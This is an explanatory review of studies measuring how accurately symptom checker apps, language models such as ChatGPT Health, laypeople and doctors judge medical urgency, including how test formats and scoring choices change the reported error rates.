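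*Triage Accuracy of Symptom Checker Apps* (Schmieding, Kopka and colleagues, 2022) repeated the 2015 audit in 2020 with the same 45 cases. Its main comparison excludes checkers that never recommended self-care, such as iTriage, which in 2015 recommended emergency care every time and so scored 33%. Among the remaining checkers, median accuracy was 59.5% in both years, but the errors had changed.

| Audit year | Emergencies right | Non-emergencies right | Self-care cases right | Over-triaged, all cases | Under-triaged, all cases |
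|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 (11 checkers) | 79% | 58% | 46% | 29% | 10% |
| 2020 (17 checkers) | 57% | 72% | 46% | 22% | 20% |

Under-triage had roughly doubled. In 2020, the checkers missed 86 emergencies, advising non-emergency care in 80 and staying at home in the other six. The two samples contained mostly different products, so the table doesn't show that individual checkers got worse. A separate Australian audit in 2020 found that checkers missed many emergencies.

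Wallace, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *The diagnostic and triage accuracy of digital and online symptom checker tools*, reviewed ten studies covering 48 checkers and found average triage accuracies between 49% and 90%. Of the three studies that reported results by urgency, two found that checkers did better on emergencies. The third tested WebMD on eye problems and found that it triaged 39% of emergencies and 88% of non-urgent cases correctly. A checker that correctly classifies chest pain as an emergency may therefore still badly underestimate the urgency of sudden vision loss.

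Online symptom checkers make errors in both directions, and by 2023 the evidence no longer supported describing them as simply "risk averse". *Triage and Diagnostic Accuracy of Online Symptom Checkers* (Riboli-Sasco, 2023) reviewed 14 studies, nine of which measured the direction of errors. Five of the nine found a tendency to over-triage, but under-triage was also common. When tested on records from a Hong Kong emergency department, Drugs.com under-triaged 24% of cases and FamilyDoctor 45%.

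### Equal accuracy, opposite errors

In a single accuracy figure, a missed heart attack counts the same as a needless appointment for a cold. The table shows two invented checkers tested on 15 cases at each level.

| | Emergencies right | Non-emergencies right | Self-care cases right | All right (of 45) | Over-triaged | Under-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checker A | 14 | 9 | 4 | 27 (60%) | 16 | 2 |
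| Checker B | 4 | 9 | 14 | 27 (60%) | 2 | 16 |

Real users don't divide evenly among the three levels of urgency. Suppose that in a realistic mix of 1,000 users, 20 have an emergency, 480 need an appointment and 500 need only self-care. If each checker's accuracy at each level stayed the same, Checker A would be right for 44% of users and Checker B for 76%. B would look much more accurate but be more dangerous, because it would miss about 15 of the emergencies, while A would miss about one.

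Some studies also report "safety", which usually counts over-triage as a success. This may explain why reviews disagree about a 2020 test of eight checkers. Wallace and colleagues and Riboli-Sasco give an average score of 90%, but *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel, 2025) gives 26%. Symptomate has the highest score in the first set of figures, at 98%, and the lowest in the second, at 11.5%. The higher figures probably count advice that was cautious enough, and the lower ones require an exact match on a six-level scale.

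### Whether the caution is deliberate

A symptom checker can't over-triage an emergency or under-triage a self-care case, so any imperfect checker will send some people with mild illnesses to a doctor. Over-triage in the 2015 results went well beyond that. Checkers were wrong about 54% of self-care cases but only 21% of emergencies.

Part of the reason is that five of the 22 checkers in the full 2020 sample had no self-care option and could only distinguish emergencies from everything else. A checker also can't listen to a chest or press on an abdomen, so a cold and an early pneumonia may produce the same answers. Riboli-Sasco adds that makers probably worry about patient safety and product liability.

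Makers can reply that the caution is deliberate, because a missed emergency does far more harm than a wasted appointment. Consistent with this view, Ilicki and colleagues, who work for the Swedish checker's maker, count over-triaged cases as safe in their 94% safety figure. Isabel Healthcare, whose checker was in the 2015 audit, responded that July with the article *BMJ Symptom Checkers study*, whose headline continues "self-diagnosis is not the answer".

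The 2020 symptom checkers advised non-emergency care for 51% of self-care cases and the emergency department for only 3%, but they missed 43% of emergencies. A deliberate policy of caution could explain the extra appointments but not the missed emergencies.

If a safety score ignores over-triage, a checker can also score well by treating every case as urgent. In the Swedish test, about three-quarters of the trials involved cases that needed immediate care, and none involved self-care cases. A checker that always answered "immediately" would have scored about 75% for accuracy and 100% for safety.

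### Checkers, language models and laypeople

Whether a checker helps depends on how well people judge urgency without one. Schmieding and colleagues compared the 2020 checkers with 91 laypeople who had assessed the same 45 cases. The median layperson recognised 73% of the emergencies, and the median checker recognised 52%. Four of the 22 checkers beat the median layperson at deciding whether a case was an emergency, and five did at deciding whether it needed professional care at all, but none did both.

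Kopka, Napierala and colleagues (2024), in *The RepVig framework for designing use-case specific representative vignettes*, added language models to the comparison and used more realistic cases. They took 45 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask doctors for advice, and two physicians agreed on the right level of care for each. The team then tested 198 laypeople, 12 checkers and five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. Judging by the published scores, only two of the cases were emergencies, 30 needed non-emergency care and 13 needed self-care.

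| Level of care needed | Laypeople | Symptom checkers | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency (2 cases) | 79% | 75% | 50% |
| Non-emergency (30 cases) | 73% | 76% | 95% |
| Self-care (13 cases) | 35% | 47% | 6% |
| All 45 cases | 62% | 68% | 68% |

The language models did best on cases that needed a doctor but not emergency care, because they nearly always advised seeing a doctor. A program that replied "see a doctor" to every post would have scored 67%, almost the same as the models. The symptom checkers were best at recognising self-care cases, but the scoring helped them somewhat, because two people entered each case and the team counted a checker as correct if either person got the right answer. Only two cases were emergencies, which is too few to rank performance on recognising them, the most important decision.

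Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel found a similar pattern in their 2025 review of 19 studies. On emergencies, symptom checkers averaged 75% accuracy, laypeople 68% and language models 67%. On self-care cases, checkers averaged 42%, laypeople 36% and language models 11%. The averages come from different sets of cases, so the small gaps on emergencies are weak evidence of a real difference. The low self-care score for language models is more convincing because it appeared in both studies that measured it.

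Those models date from 2023 or earlier. Brown (2025), in *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage*, compared GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with NHS 111 online on ten simulated cases. Both models recognised all five emergencies, while NHS 111 under-triaged one. NHS 111 was right about all five non-emergencies, but the models recommended emergency assessment for a kidney infection that didn't need it. The errors again went in opposite directions. The sample is small, however, and a system that catches all five emergencies could still have a true sensitivity of only about 55%.

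Newer models don't always err towards caution. *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage* (2026), which used Japanese cases written in everyday language, found that the model persistently under-triaged red flags, the symptoms that call for urgent care by themselves. It still did so after the researchers changed its settings to make its answers more consistent.

Software that is accurate on its own may not make its users' decisions more accurate. In an experiment reported by Kopka, Wang and colleagues in *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, laypeople's decisions improved from 53% to 65% correct with a good symptom checker but stayed at about 54% with a language model. HealthCapital's *Too Cautious for the Healthcare System* suggests that a cautious chatbot may not help if it nearly always recommends seeing a doctor, because that advice gives people little to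 base a decision on.

Family doctors are still harder to beat. *Evaluating the use of red flags by online symptom checkers* (Sutaria, Devakumar and colleagues, 2025) compared four checkers with four doctors on 51 cases. The doctors caught 86% of the emergencies and the checkers 77%, a difference that could be due to chance. The doctors were clearly better at recognising cases that weren't emergencies, at 92% against 83%. They also asked about 72% of the relevant red flags, compared with 37% for the checkers. Healthily, which asked roughly twice as many questions as the other checkers, covered 60%. Asking more questions probably makes a checker safer, but it also gives a worried user more chances to give up.

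### What written cases leave out

Clinicians write most vignettes after they know the diagnosis. One of the 2015 cases describes a swollen eyelid and includes what a doctor found by pressing on it, which a person at home might not know to check. In *How to Evaluate the Accuracy of Symptom Checkers*, Kopka and Feufel (2026) also say that standard vignettes are unusually clear-cut. The choice of cases can also change which product looks best. Drugs.com ranked first of 12 checkers on the 2015 cases and seventh on the Reddit posts, while NHS 111 rose from eighth to joint first. Some of these changes may come from product updates, since the two tests were about three years apart.

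A symptom checker's advice also depends on who enters the symptoms. In the Swedish study, seven physicians entered each case as if they were the patient. Ilicki and colleagues excluded 58 of the 483 trials because the physician had left out a symptom or added one, and another 35 because the cases were too vague. In one of the vague cases, a woman had a cough and chest heaviness. The right urgency depended on whether she was breathless at rest or only when active, but the case didn't include that detail. Anxious patients describing their own symptoms are unlikely to be more consistent than physicians entering written cases.

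Experts also disagree about reference labels. Riboli-Sasco describes a study in which 14 family doctors triaged 50 cases, and the researchers combined their answers into a consensus in three ways. Depending on the method, individual doctors matched the consensus 82%, 69% or 80% of the time, while the checker scored 85%, 92% or 88%. A gap of a few points between two products may therefore reflect how the researchers set the labels. In the Swedish study, three of the authors set the labels using the national protocol on which their company had built the checker. The checker's 91% accuracy therefore partly measures how closely it follows that protocol.

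Tests on real patients give an even wider range of results. The table shows four studies from Riboli-Sasco's review, each testing one checker.

| Patients | Compared with | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 126 app users, Netherlands | A nurse's telephone triage | 81% |
| 581 emergency and family practice patients, Canada | Physicians' judgement | 73% |
| 25,333 emergency patients, UK | A triage nurse in person | 31% |
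| 429 emergency patients, Canada | A triage nurse in person | 27% |

Much of this spread probably comes from differences in the urgency scales. The Dutch study had two urgency levels, while the nurses in the last two studies used five-level hospital scales, which leave more room for disagreement. None of these figures measures what happened to the patients afterwards, so a checker that disagreed with the nurse may sometimes have been right.

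The study of 581 Canadian patients comes closest to weighing needless visits against harmful delays. Patients chose the right place to seek care 58% of the time, compared with 73% for the checker. Following the checker's advice could have cut hospital visits by 55%, but delay could have caused harm in 2% to 3% of cases. If both percentages apply to the same group, following the advice is worthwhile only if a harmful delay is less than roughly 20 times as bad as a needless visit.

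## The ChatGPT Health stress test and its replication

Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of emergencies. The team, at Mount Sinai, began testing two days after the product's launch and published in *Nature Medicine* in February. A second team then gave the same cases to six other models. These models under-triaged 17% to 50% of emergencies, depending on how the team asked for the answers and scored them.

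### How the Mount Sinai team tested the product

The team wrote 30 clinical scenarios across 21 medical fields. The scenarios included a sore throat, a growing mole and a swollen calf after a long flight. Each had two versions, one with only symptoms and history and another that added measurements such as vital signs and blood tests. This produced 60 vignettes similar to those in the symptom checker audits.

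Each vignette had 16 variants, covering every combination of four factors: whether the patient was described as Black or had no stated race, whether the patient was a man or a woman, whether a friend or relative played down the symptoms, and whether the patient faced an obstacle such as having no insurance. Five team members entered each of the resulting 960 prompts in a new conversation between 9 and 11 January. Their log lists the underlying model as a version of GPT-5 mini.

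The prompt told ChatGPT Health to use only the information in the message. It had to give a short explanation, a confidence percentage and one of four letters:

- A: monitor at home
- B: see a doctor in the next few weeks
- C: see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours
- D: go to the emergency department now

ChatGPT Health had to choose a letter even when it would normally have asked a question. Three physicians independently set the reference labels using guidelines from 56 professional societies. Their agreement was very high (0.90, where 1 is perfect). They gave 30 vignettes a single correct letter and the other 30 two neighbouring letters, either of which counted as correct.

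| Correct answer | Vignettes | Right | Under-triaged | Over-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: home | 8 | 35% | Not possible | 65% |
| B: weeks | 8 | 93% | 6% | 1% |
| C: 24 to 48 hours | 10 | 77% | 1% | 22% |
| D: emergency department | 4 | 48% | 52% | Not possible |
| Two acceptable letters | 30 | 96% | 1% | 3% |

ChatGPT Health did best on cases of moderate urgency. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that very mild and very severe cases may be rare in its training data, which would bias its answers towards the middle of the urgency scale.

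The 65% over-triage figure comes from only four scenarios: a sore throat, harmless palpitations, blood in the urine after exercise, and bright red rectal bleeding in a young adult. ChatGPT Health told the patient with rectal bleeding to see a doctor in 31 of 32 answers. Some doctors would defend that advice, so part of the 65% depends on a debatable label.

### Reassuring relatives, race and gender

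On the vignettes with two acceptable letters, ChatGPT Health departed from its baseline answer in 32 of 240 responses (13.3%) when a friend or relative played down the symptoms, and in 8 of 240 (3.3%) when there was no such comment. The rate was four times as high with the comment, but the published odds ratio is larger, at 11.7 (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6), because it comes from a statistical model that allows for some cases being much easier to shift than others.

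Of the 40 changed answers, 21 moved towards less urgent care and 19 towards more urgent care, so the comments seem to have made the advice less stable without consistently making it less urgent. Almost all the answers stayed within the acceptable range. On urgent and emergency vignettes with one correct letter, under-triage was slightly less common with the comment (15 of 112) than without it (20 of 112), but the difference could be due to chance.

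The team found no significant effect of race, gender or obstacles to care. On the same urgent and emergency vignettes, ChatGPT Health under-triaged Black patients in 19 of 112 responses and patients with no stated race in 16 of 112. The counts for women and men were also 19 and 16. These numbers are too small to rule out bias. The confidence interval for race runs from about half to more than seven times the odds of under-triage.

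### Crisis messages that appeared unpredictably

ChatGPT Health can show a banner that links to the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline. For one patient with suicidal thoughts, the banner appeared in all 16 variants of the vignette that described only symptoms, but in none of the 16 that added normal blood results. The team then added more scenarios, for a total of seven, with 14 vignettes and 224 responses. The banner appeared with 41 responses (18%) and never appeared for 10 of the vignettes.

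Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) quotes the senior author, Girish Nadkarni, calling the crisis alerts "inverted relative to clinical risk". The evidence that the alerts were inconsistent is stronger than the evidence that they were inverted. The crisis banner appeared 16 times out of 96 in the three scenarios where the patient mentioned a suicide method. It appeared 23 times out of 96 in the three where the patient had active suicidal thoughts but mentioned no method, and all 23 came from a single scenario. The banner is also separate from the written advice. Only 1 of 64 responses to the psychiatric vignettes with one correct triage letter recommended less urgent care than the patient needed.

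### The two diagnoses behind the 52%

The emergency figure is 33 of 64 responses to four vignettes about two diagnoses, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (DKA). In all 33, ChatGPT Health chose C, seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

Asthma accounts for 28 of the 33. The patient is 36 and has been wheezing for 12 hours, with only partial relief from four uses of a rescue inhaler. In the version with measurements, peak flow is 320 litres a minute against a personal best of 520, and carbon dioxide in the blood is slightly raised. Fast breathing in an asthma attack normally lowers carbon dioxide, so a raised level can mean the patient is tiring. ChatGPT Health identified this warning sign in its explanation but cited the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring.

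The other five misses came from the DKA vignette with measurements. The patient has type 1 diabetes, a glucose of 320 mg/dL, ketones of 2.8 mmol/L and a blood pH of 7.31. The ketones and pH fall just short of the usual cut-offs for diagnosing DKA, which are ketones of at least 3 and a pH below 7.3. ChatGPT Health recognised early or mild DKA, but in 5 of 16 responses it recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. Even mild DKA can worsen within hours, so the team considered it an emergency. In the symptom-only version, ChatGPT Health sent the patient to the emergency department all 16 times.

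After reviewers questioned the small number of emergencies, the team tested four textbook ones: a stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a torn aorta. ChatGPT Health got all 128 responses right. Adding these to the original 64 responses would lower the under-triage rate to 17%, and also leaving out asthma would lower it to 3%. The rate therefore depends heavily on which emergencies a test includes.

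In the study's published peer-review file, one reviewer also pointed out that the 960 responses weren't really separate tests, because the variants barely changed the product's answers. The 16 responses to each vignette are closer to 16 repeats of one test. The responses to this asthma case show that ChatGPT Health handled it badly, but not how often it fails in emergencies generally.

The asthma result still matters because a person with a slowly worsening illness may be more likely to consult a chatbot than someone having a stroke. Nadkarni told NPR that the product struggled when there was an "element of time" (Riddle, 2026, *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn*). Ranji drew broader conclusions in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, describing the under-triage as systematic and advising patients not to use public language models for triage.

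### OpenAI's objection

OpenAI welcomed the research but said the study didn't reflect how people use ChatGPT Health, according to Medical Economics' *ChatGPT Health missed half of medical emergencies in first independent safety test* (2026). A spokesperson said the company had built the product for conversations in which people answer follow-up questions. The company added that only a limited number of users had access and that it was still improving safety before a wider release.

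A reviewer had raised a similar concern before publication and suggested letting the model answer freely and then matching its answers to the four levels. Ramaswamy and colleagues kept the letters because they make scoring reproducible, and listed the format as a limitation. They didn't test any other wording. They also argued that real users give messier and less complete information than the vignettes contain, so the 52% was probably a lower bound.

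### The same cases in four formats

*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the format affected the results. The study used the baseline variant of all 60 vignettes, with no comment from a relative and no obstacle to care. It tested GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

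The team changed the wording of the case, the form of the answer, or both. For the patient-style wording, the team used a language model to rewrite each vignette as an ordinary message without adding or removing facts. A physician checked the rewrites, and the team replaced eight that had changed the content or its apparent urgency. In the "scaffold removed" format, the team kept the original case but deleted the instructions about letters, confidence and questions.

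| Format | Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Right, all 60 vignettes | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact prompt | Original | Explanation, letter and confidence | 81.8% | 17% |
| Scaffold removed | Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35% |
| Patient-style, free text | Rewritten | Free text | 78.7% | 50% |
| Patient-style, forced letter | Rewritten | One letter only | 84.4% | 21% |

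Overall accuracy varied by less than six percentage points, but the highest emergency under-triage rate was triple the lowest. Only four of the 60 vignettes count towards the emergency rate, so a large change in that rate barely affects overall accuracy.

Two language models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, acted as judges and converted the free-text answers into letters. With the scaffold removed, the emergency under-triage rate is 46% using one judge's labels and 25% using the other's. Most of the gap comes from six answers to the symptom-only DKA vignette. The first judge labeled one of them as sending the patient to the emergency department, and the second labeled five that way.

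The results are also relevant to the claim that 52% is a lower bound. When the models had to choose a letter, patient-style wording slightly improved overall accuracy and added only two missed emergencies in 48 responses, so everyday language alone did little harm. But the rewrites kept every clinical fact, so the results don't show what happens when a user leaves out something important.

### How advice to go to hospital can count as a miss

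The symptom-only DKA vignette shows how a sensible answer can become an error. The scoring works in five steps:

1. A person with type 1 diabetes describes symptoms of DKA but gives no glucose or ketone reading.
2. The model replies that this looks like DKA. It tells the person to check glucose and ketones now and be seen today, and to go to the emergency department if the readings are high or they can't check.
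3. The judge scores the main recommendation, "be seen today", and ignores the conditional part, as instructed.
4. The scale has no option for "today", so the judge picks C, a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.
5. The reference label is D, so the answer counts as under-triage.

Someone with DKA who followed this advice would usually reach hospital, because they would go if their reading was high or if they had no meter. The drawbacks are a delay of a few minutes for the test and the risk of a wrong reading. When the team gave the models the same message but required a single-letter answer, the models chose D in all 12 responses.

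By the team's keyword count, 60% of the free-text answers made emergency care depend on something the patient had to check or watch for, including 34 of the 48 answers to the emergency vignettes. By another count, 37% of answers contained at least one direct question to the patient. A test that scores only the first reply leaves out what happens after the person answers, which multi-turn tests can include.

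Counting every conditional answer as correct would be too generous. One of ChatGPT Health's DKA answers told the patient to seek emergency care sooner if persistent vomiting developed. A ketone test can detect the danger now, whereas a patient relying on that condition would have to get worse first. Scoring would be fairer if it considered whether a person with the emergency already meets the condition, whether they can check it at home, and what the answer tells them to do if they can't.

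The asthma answers are harder to defend in this way. The models typically told the symptom-only patient to be seen within hours, at an urgent care clinic or an emergency department. No quick home test would show which of the two the patient needs. The physician who audited the replication didn't think this patient clearly needed the emergency department, but Ramaswamy told NBC News that any doctor would send the asthma patient there.

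The 50% in free text and the original 52% reflect different advice. In free text, the models recommended same-day care, and the judges chose the closest lettered option. In the original test, ChatGPT Health itself chose the option that allowed a wait of 24 to 48 hours.

### What the format can't explain

The exact-prompt test used the original study's wording and answer format, so differences between its results and ChatGPT Health's must come mainly from other factors, such as the model, the product's settings or the variants. The table shows how many responses sent the patient to the emergency department, with both counts where the two judges disagreed.

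| Vignette | ChatGPT Health, 16 variants | Six models, exact prompt | Six models, patient-style free text | Six models, patient-style letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma with measurements | 3 of 16 | 12 of 12 | 7 or 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 1 of 16 | 4 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
| DKA with measurements | 11 of 16 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| DKA, symptoms only | 16 of 16 | 12 of 12 | 3 or 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |

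On the asthma vignette with measurements, ChatGPT Health chose the emergency department 3 times out of 16, while the other models chose it every time. The letter format can't explain that gap. A plausible cause is that ChatGPT Health was running a weaker "mini" model, but the replication didn't test ChatGPT Health itself, so its results can't confirm this.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues compare their 17% with ChatGPT Health's results on the four baseline variants, where it missed one of the four emergencies. That comparison makes ChatGPT Health look better than it should, because in the symptom-only asthma vignette, the baseline was the only one of the 16 variants for which it chose the emergency department. Since the variants functioned much like repeats, the 33 misses in 64 responses are a better guide to how it handled these four cases.

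Using only the baseline variants may also overstate the six models' performance. In a smaller test, the same team gave Claude Opus 4.6 all 16 variants of the two symptom-only emergencies. Claude recommended emergency care in 13 of 16 responses without a comment from a friend or relative, but in only 3 of 16 with one. For DKA alone, the count fell from 8 of 8 to 1 of 8. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in all 32 of its responses. Reassurance from a relative can therefore lead some models to miss even a clear emergency. The original study didn't find this effect for ChatGPT Health.

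Fraile Navarro and colleagues' first finding also reversed. An earlier version of their paper used 17 new scenarios and found that five models did better with natural messages and free-text answers (70.1%) than with the exam-style prompt (63.6%). In one asthma case, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the letter for emergency care in at most 24% of responses, but recommended emergency care every time in free text. With the original vignettes, however, free text did slightly worse than the exact prompt. The team changed "not model capability" in the title to "not only model capability", and no longer argues that natural conversation generally improves performance.

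The team also collected new answers for each format instead of rescoring the same ones, so part of the change from 50% to 21% may reflect a real difference in what the models recommended. The sample is also small, with two runs per model and vignette in three of the formats and one run in the fourth.

One physician audited the scoring on 24 answers, which the team had selected to include many difficult ones. The physician rated 23 of them and judged 20 safe. On 15 contested answers, the physician's own choice of care fell within the reference labels only six times. This suggests that some "model errors" are disagreements between doctors, but it is weak evidence for replacing labels on which three other physicians had agreed closely.

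### What measurements changed

The most relevant result for people who share their own data is that errors on vignettes with measurements were mostly over-triage. In the replication's patient-style free-text answers, these vignettes had 76 over-triage and 34 under-triage judgements. Errors on symptom-only vignettes were split almost evenly, with 94 over-triage and 103 under-triage judgements.

The symptom-only vignettes had more errors of both kinds, so these counts don't show that measurements make models more likely to over-triage. Adding measurements removed about two-thirds of the under-triage and about a fifth of the over-triage, so most of the remaining errors were over-triage. ChatGPT Health's results show a different pattern. The table gives its rates for the 30 vignettes with one correct letter and the six models' rates for all 60.

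| Test | Information | Under-triaged | Over-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Health | Symptoms only | 9% | 36% |
| ChatGPT Health | With measurements | 9% | 13% |
| Six models, free text | Symptoms only | 14% | 13% |
| Six models, free text | With measurements | 5% | 11% |

Measurements made ChatGPT Health much less likely to send people with minor problems to a doctor. Its over-triage of home-care cases fell from 95% to 34%. Its under-triage of emergencies rose from 47% to 56%, but that increase could easily be due to chance. The two tests used different case sets and answer formats, so they don't show that measurements consistently make advice more urgent or less urgent.

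Normal measurements can mislead. In several DKA answers, ChatGPT Health described normal potassium and creatinine (a marker of kidney function) as reassuring, although neither result rules out DKA. A long health record will contain many other normal values that are irrelevant to the suspected danger.

To create the symptom-only vignettes, the Mount Sinai team removed the measurements but kept the same reference label. Fraile Navarro and colleagues point out that someone with known type 1 diabetes would normally have a glucose reading. An assistant could therefore ask for it. The vignettes with data gave tidy clinic results with units and normal ranges. A watch export or sensor log may contain faults, gaps and old values, so these accuracy figures are probably too high for raw personal data.

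### Where the urgency gets lost

Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, examined the internal values of three smaller models: Google's Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters, Gemma 3 with 12 billion, and Qwen3-8B. Asking the models to answer with a letter instead of free text lowered the smaller Gemma's accuracy by 17 points. It raised the larger Gemma's by 10 points and Qwen's by 7, though Qwen's change could be due to chance.

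The team trained a simple classifier to detect from a model's internal activity whether emergency care was an acceptable answer. Using activity recorded while the model read the patient's description, the classifier ranked a case where emergency care was acceptable above one where it wasn't 95% to 100% of the time. With activity from just before the model chose its answer letter, the figure was 87% for the smaller Gemma, 84% for the larger one and 53% for Qwen, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

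This fits the idea that a model can recognise an emergency and still choose the wrong letter, but doesn't prove it, because a classifier can find information that the model doesn't use. When the team altered features linked to the answer format in the smaller Gemma, at most 2 of its 60 answers changed. The models also process text from left to right, so the letter options at the end can't affect how they process the description before them. Some of the similarity between formats at that stage is therefore automatic.

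The layout of the options explains much of the smaller Gemma's problem. In 14 cases it gave the right free-text advice but the wrong letter, each time choosing "a few weeks" when the correct answer was "24 to 48 hours". Shuffling the letters assigned to the options raised its accuracy from 55% to 70%, close to its 72% in free text. Conditional answers explained little of the difference between formats in any of the three models, so they are only one source of measured error. These results come from small models and don't show why ChatGPT Health failed.

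### A triage prompt that reached 90%

The replication also tested whether better instructions would help. The new prompt asked the model to act as an experienced clinician doing remote triage, and to separate how serious a condition is from how soon someone must see the patient. For example, an underactive thyroid can be a lifelong problem, but the patient can wait weeks to be seen, while a severe allergic reaction needs immediate care. The model then chose between the emergency department, urgent care, a routine appointment and self-care.

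GPT-5.3 Instant reached 90.0% with this prompt, the highest accuracy in the paper. Results for the other models were mixed. The table compares this prompt with the simple request for a letter, using the same patient-style messages.

| Model | Simple letter request | Triage prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 86.7% | 90.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 85.8% | 88.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, extended reasoning | 87.5% | 83.3% |
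| Claude Opus 4.6, extended reasoning | 85.0% | 81.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.0% | 73.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.7% | 66.7% |
| Average | 84.4% | 80.6% |

The prompt helped both GPT models and made the other four worse. GPT-5.3 Instant's gain was two vignettes out of 60, and the team ran each vignette only once with the new prompt. Both Claude models did better with extended reasoning off, mainly because they over-triaged fewer symptom-only cases. Fraile Navarro and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis to test. They don't report separate results for the four emergency vignettes, so the 90% doesn't show that the prompt fixed the missed emergencies. A company that adopts such a prompt would need to test it on its own model.

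### Confidence ratings and newer models

ChatGPT Health's stated confidence was only slightly lower when its answers were wrong, averaging 76% compared with 79% for correct answers. It didn't predict accuracy after the team adjusted for vignette difficulty. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) found that the chatbots reported high confidence in 95.6% of 1,665 responses, including all 23 that under-triaged an emergency. Escalating only when a chatbot reported low confidence would have caught none of those 23 errors.

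Newer general chatbots have done better on breathing problems, the area where ChatGPT Health under-triaged most often. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared 150 responses from each of three models to patients' respiratory questions.

| Model | Under-triaged, all responses | Over-triaged, all responses | Under-triaged, high-risk responses |
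|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.5 | 4.7% | 5.3% | 4 of 50 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 9.3% | 6.7% | 8 of 50 |
| Grok 4.1 | 13.3% | 7.3% | 11 of 50 |

ChatGPT-5.5's 8% under-triage rate on high-risk questions is far below ChatGPT Health's 88% on the two asthma vignettes, but the questions were different and the 8% comes from a study of a general chatbot. That 8% is well above the rate of under 1% that OpenAI reported in July for emergencies in its own evaluations. Mount Sinai says it plans to test updated versions of ChatGPT Health. Running the original asthma and DKA vignettes on the current product, with all 16 variants and both letter and free-text answers, would help separate improvements in the model from effects of the format.

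## Asking, advising and what users do next

A worried user's first message rarely includes all the relevant details. It may be just "I feel dizzy", and the assistant has to decide whether to ask a question or give advice immediately. The user then has to find the advice in the reply, believe it and act on it. In recent tests, language models often gave advice before they had enough information, and people who used chatbots did not choose better care than people who used other sources, mostly search engines.

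### When the right response is a question

Hua and colleagues released CARE-Bench in August 2026 to test how AI assistants choose between asking for more information and recommending a level of care. They built its 500 cases from online medical consultations, simulated family-practice appointments and patients' messages to clinicians. Each case presents the patient's story in one to three stages, and the benchmark has 1,059 stages in total. At each stage, one of four actions is correct: ask for more information, recommend self-care or monitoring, recommend non-urgent professional care, or recommend urgent care, which includes same-day care.

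The right action can change as the patient says more. One patient first describes severe abdominal pain a couple of weeks ago, with ongoing back pain and frequent urination. The correct action becomes urgent care when she adds, in her second message, that a clinic found blood in her urine but no infection, and that she feels faint whenever she stands up.

The models reply in ordinary prose, so the team needed a way to turn each reply into one of the four actions:

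1. The model receives everything the patient has said so far as one message and writes a reply of up to 300 tokens, or about 225 words.
2. GPT-5.5 reads the message and the reply, without seeing the correct answer, and codes what the reply tells the patient to do.
3. If the reply contains several actions, GPT-5.5 codes the strongest one that applies now. "See your doctor this week. How long has this lasted?" counts as non-urgent care, not as asking.
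4. A warning to seek emergency care if some new sign appears doesn't count as urgent care unless the patient already has that sign.

Hua and colleagues tested 11 models on 269 stages kept out of development. They first gave the models only the patient's words, then added a short instruction to be brief, give the next action now, ask questions only if the answer is needed to choose an action, and put any urgent advice first.

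The main score, macro-F1, is an average over the four actions. For each action, it combines how often the model was right when it chose that action with how often it chose that action at the stages that called for it. A perfect model scores 100, and a program that always recommended a routine appointment would score 13. The 11 models scored between 31 and 50 without the instruction and between 47 and 63 with it, and ten of them improved.

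| Correct action | Stages | Models chose it, no instruction | Models chose it, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more information | 74 | 19.0% | 33.5% |
| Self-care or monitoring | 49 | 54.7% | 45.3% |
| Non-urgent care | 95 | 47.8% | 73.4% |
| Urgent care | 51 | 72.9% | 75.8% |

Even with the instruction, the models asked questions without giving advice in only a third of the answers where that was the correct action. In 42% of those answers, they recommended a non-urgent visit instead. After booking an appointment for next week, a user may end the conversation before mentioning a weak arm. The recommendation may also lead someone who only skipped lunch to book an unnecessary appointment. Some doctors would still call it a safe reply to a vague message.

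The instruction also changed which mistakes the models made. The last column of the next table covers stages where the right action was to ask or to recommend self-care.

| Model | Macro-F1, without → with | Urgent stages missed (of 51) | Professional care recommended needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 44.5 → 63.4 | 8 → 12 | 62% → 35% |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 44.7 → 56.8 | 3 → 10 | 64% → 59% |
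| GPT-5.5 | 46.2 → 50.3 | 8 → 5 | 43% → 57% |
| Gemini Pro | 34.6 → 46.9 | 23 → 19 | 7% → 15% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest score with the instruction, but it missed more urgent stages than before. Four other models also missed more, although the instruction told them to put urgent advice first. There were only 51 urgent stages, so a change of a few cases could be chance. But a company that added such an instruction and checked only the overall score wouldn't notice the extra misses.

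### Three kinds of advice in one reply

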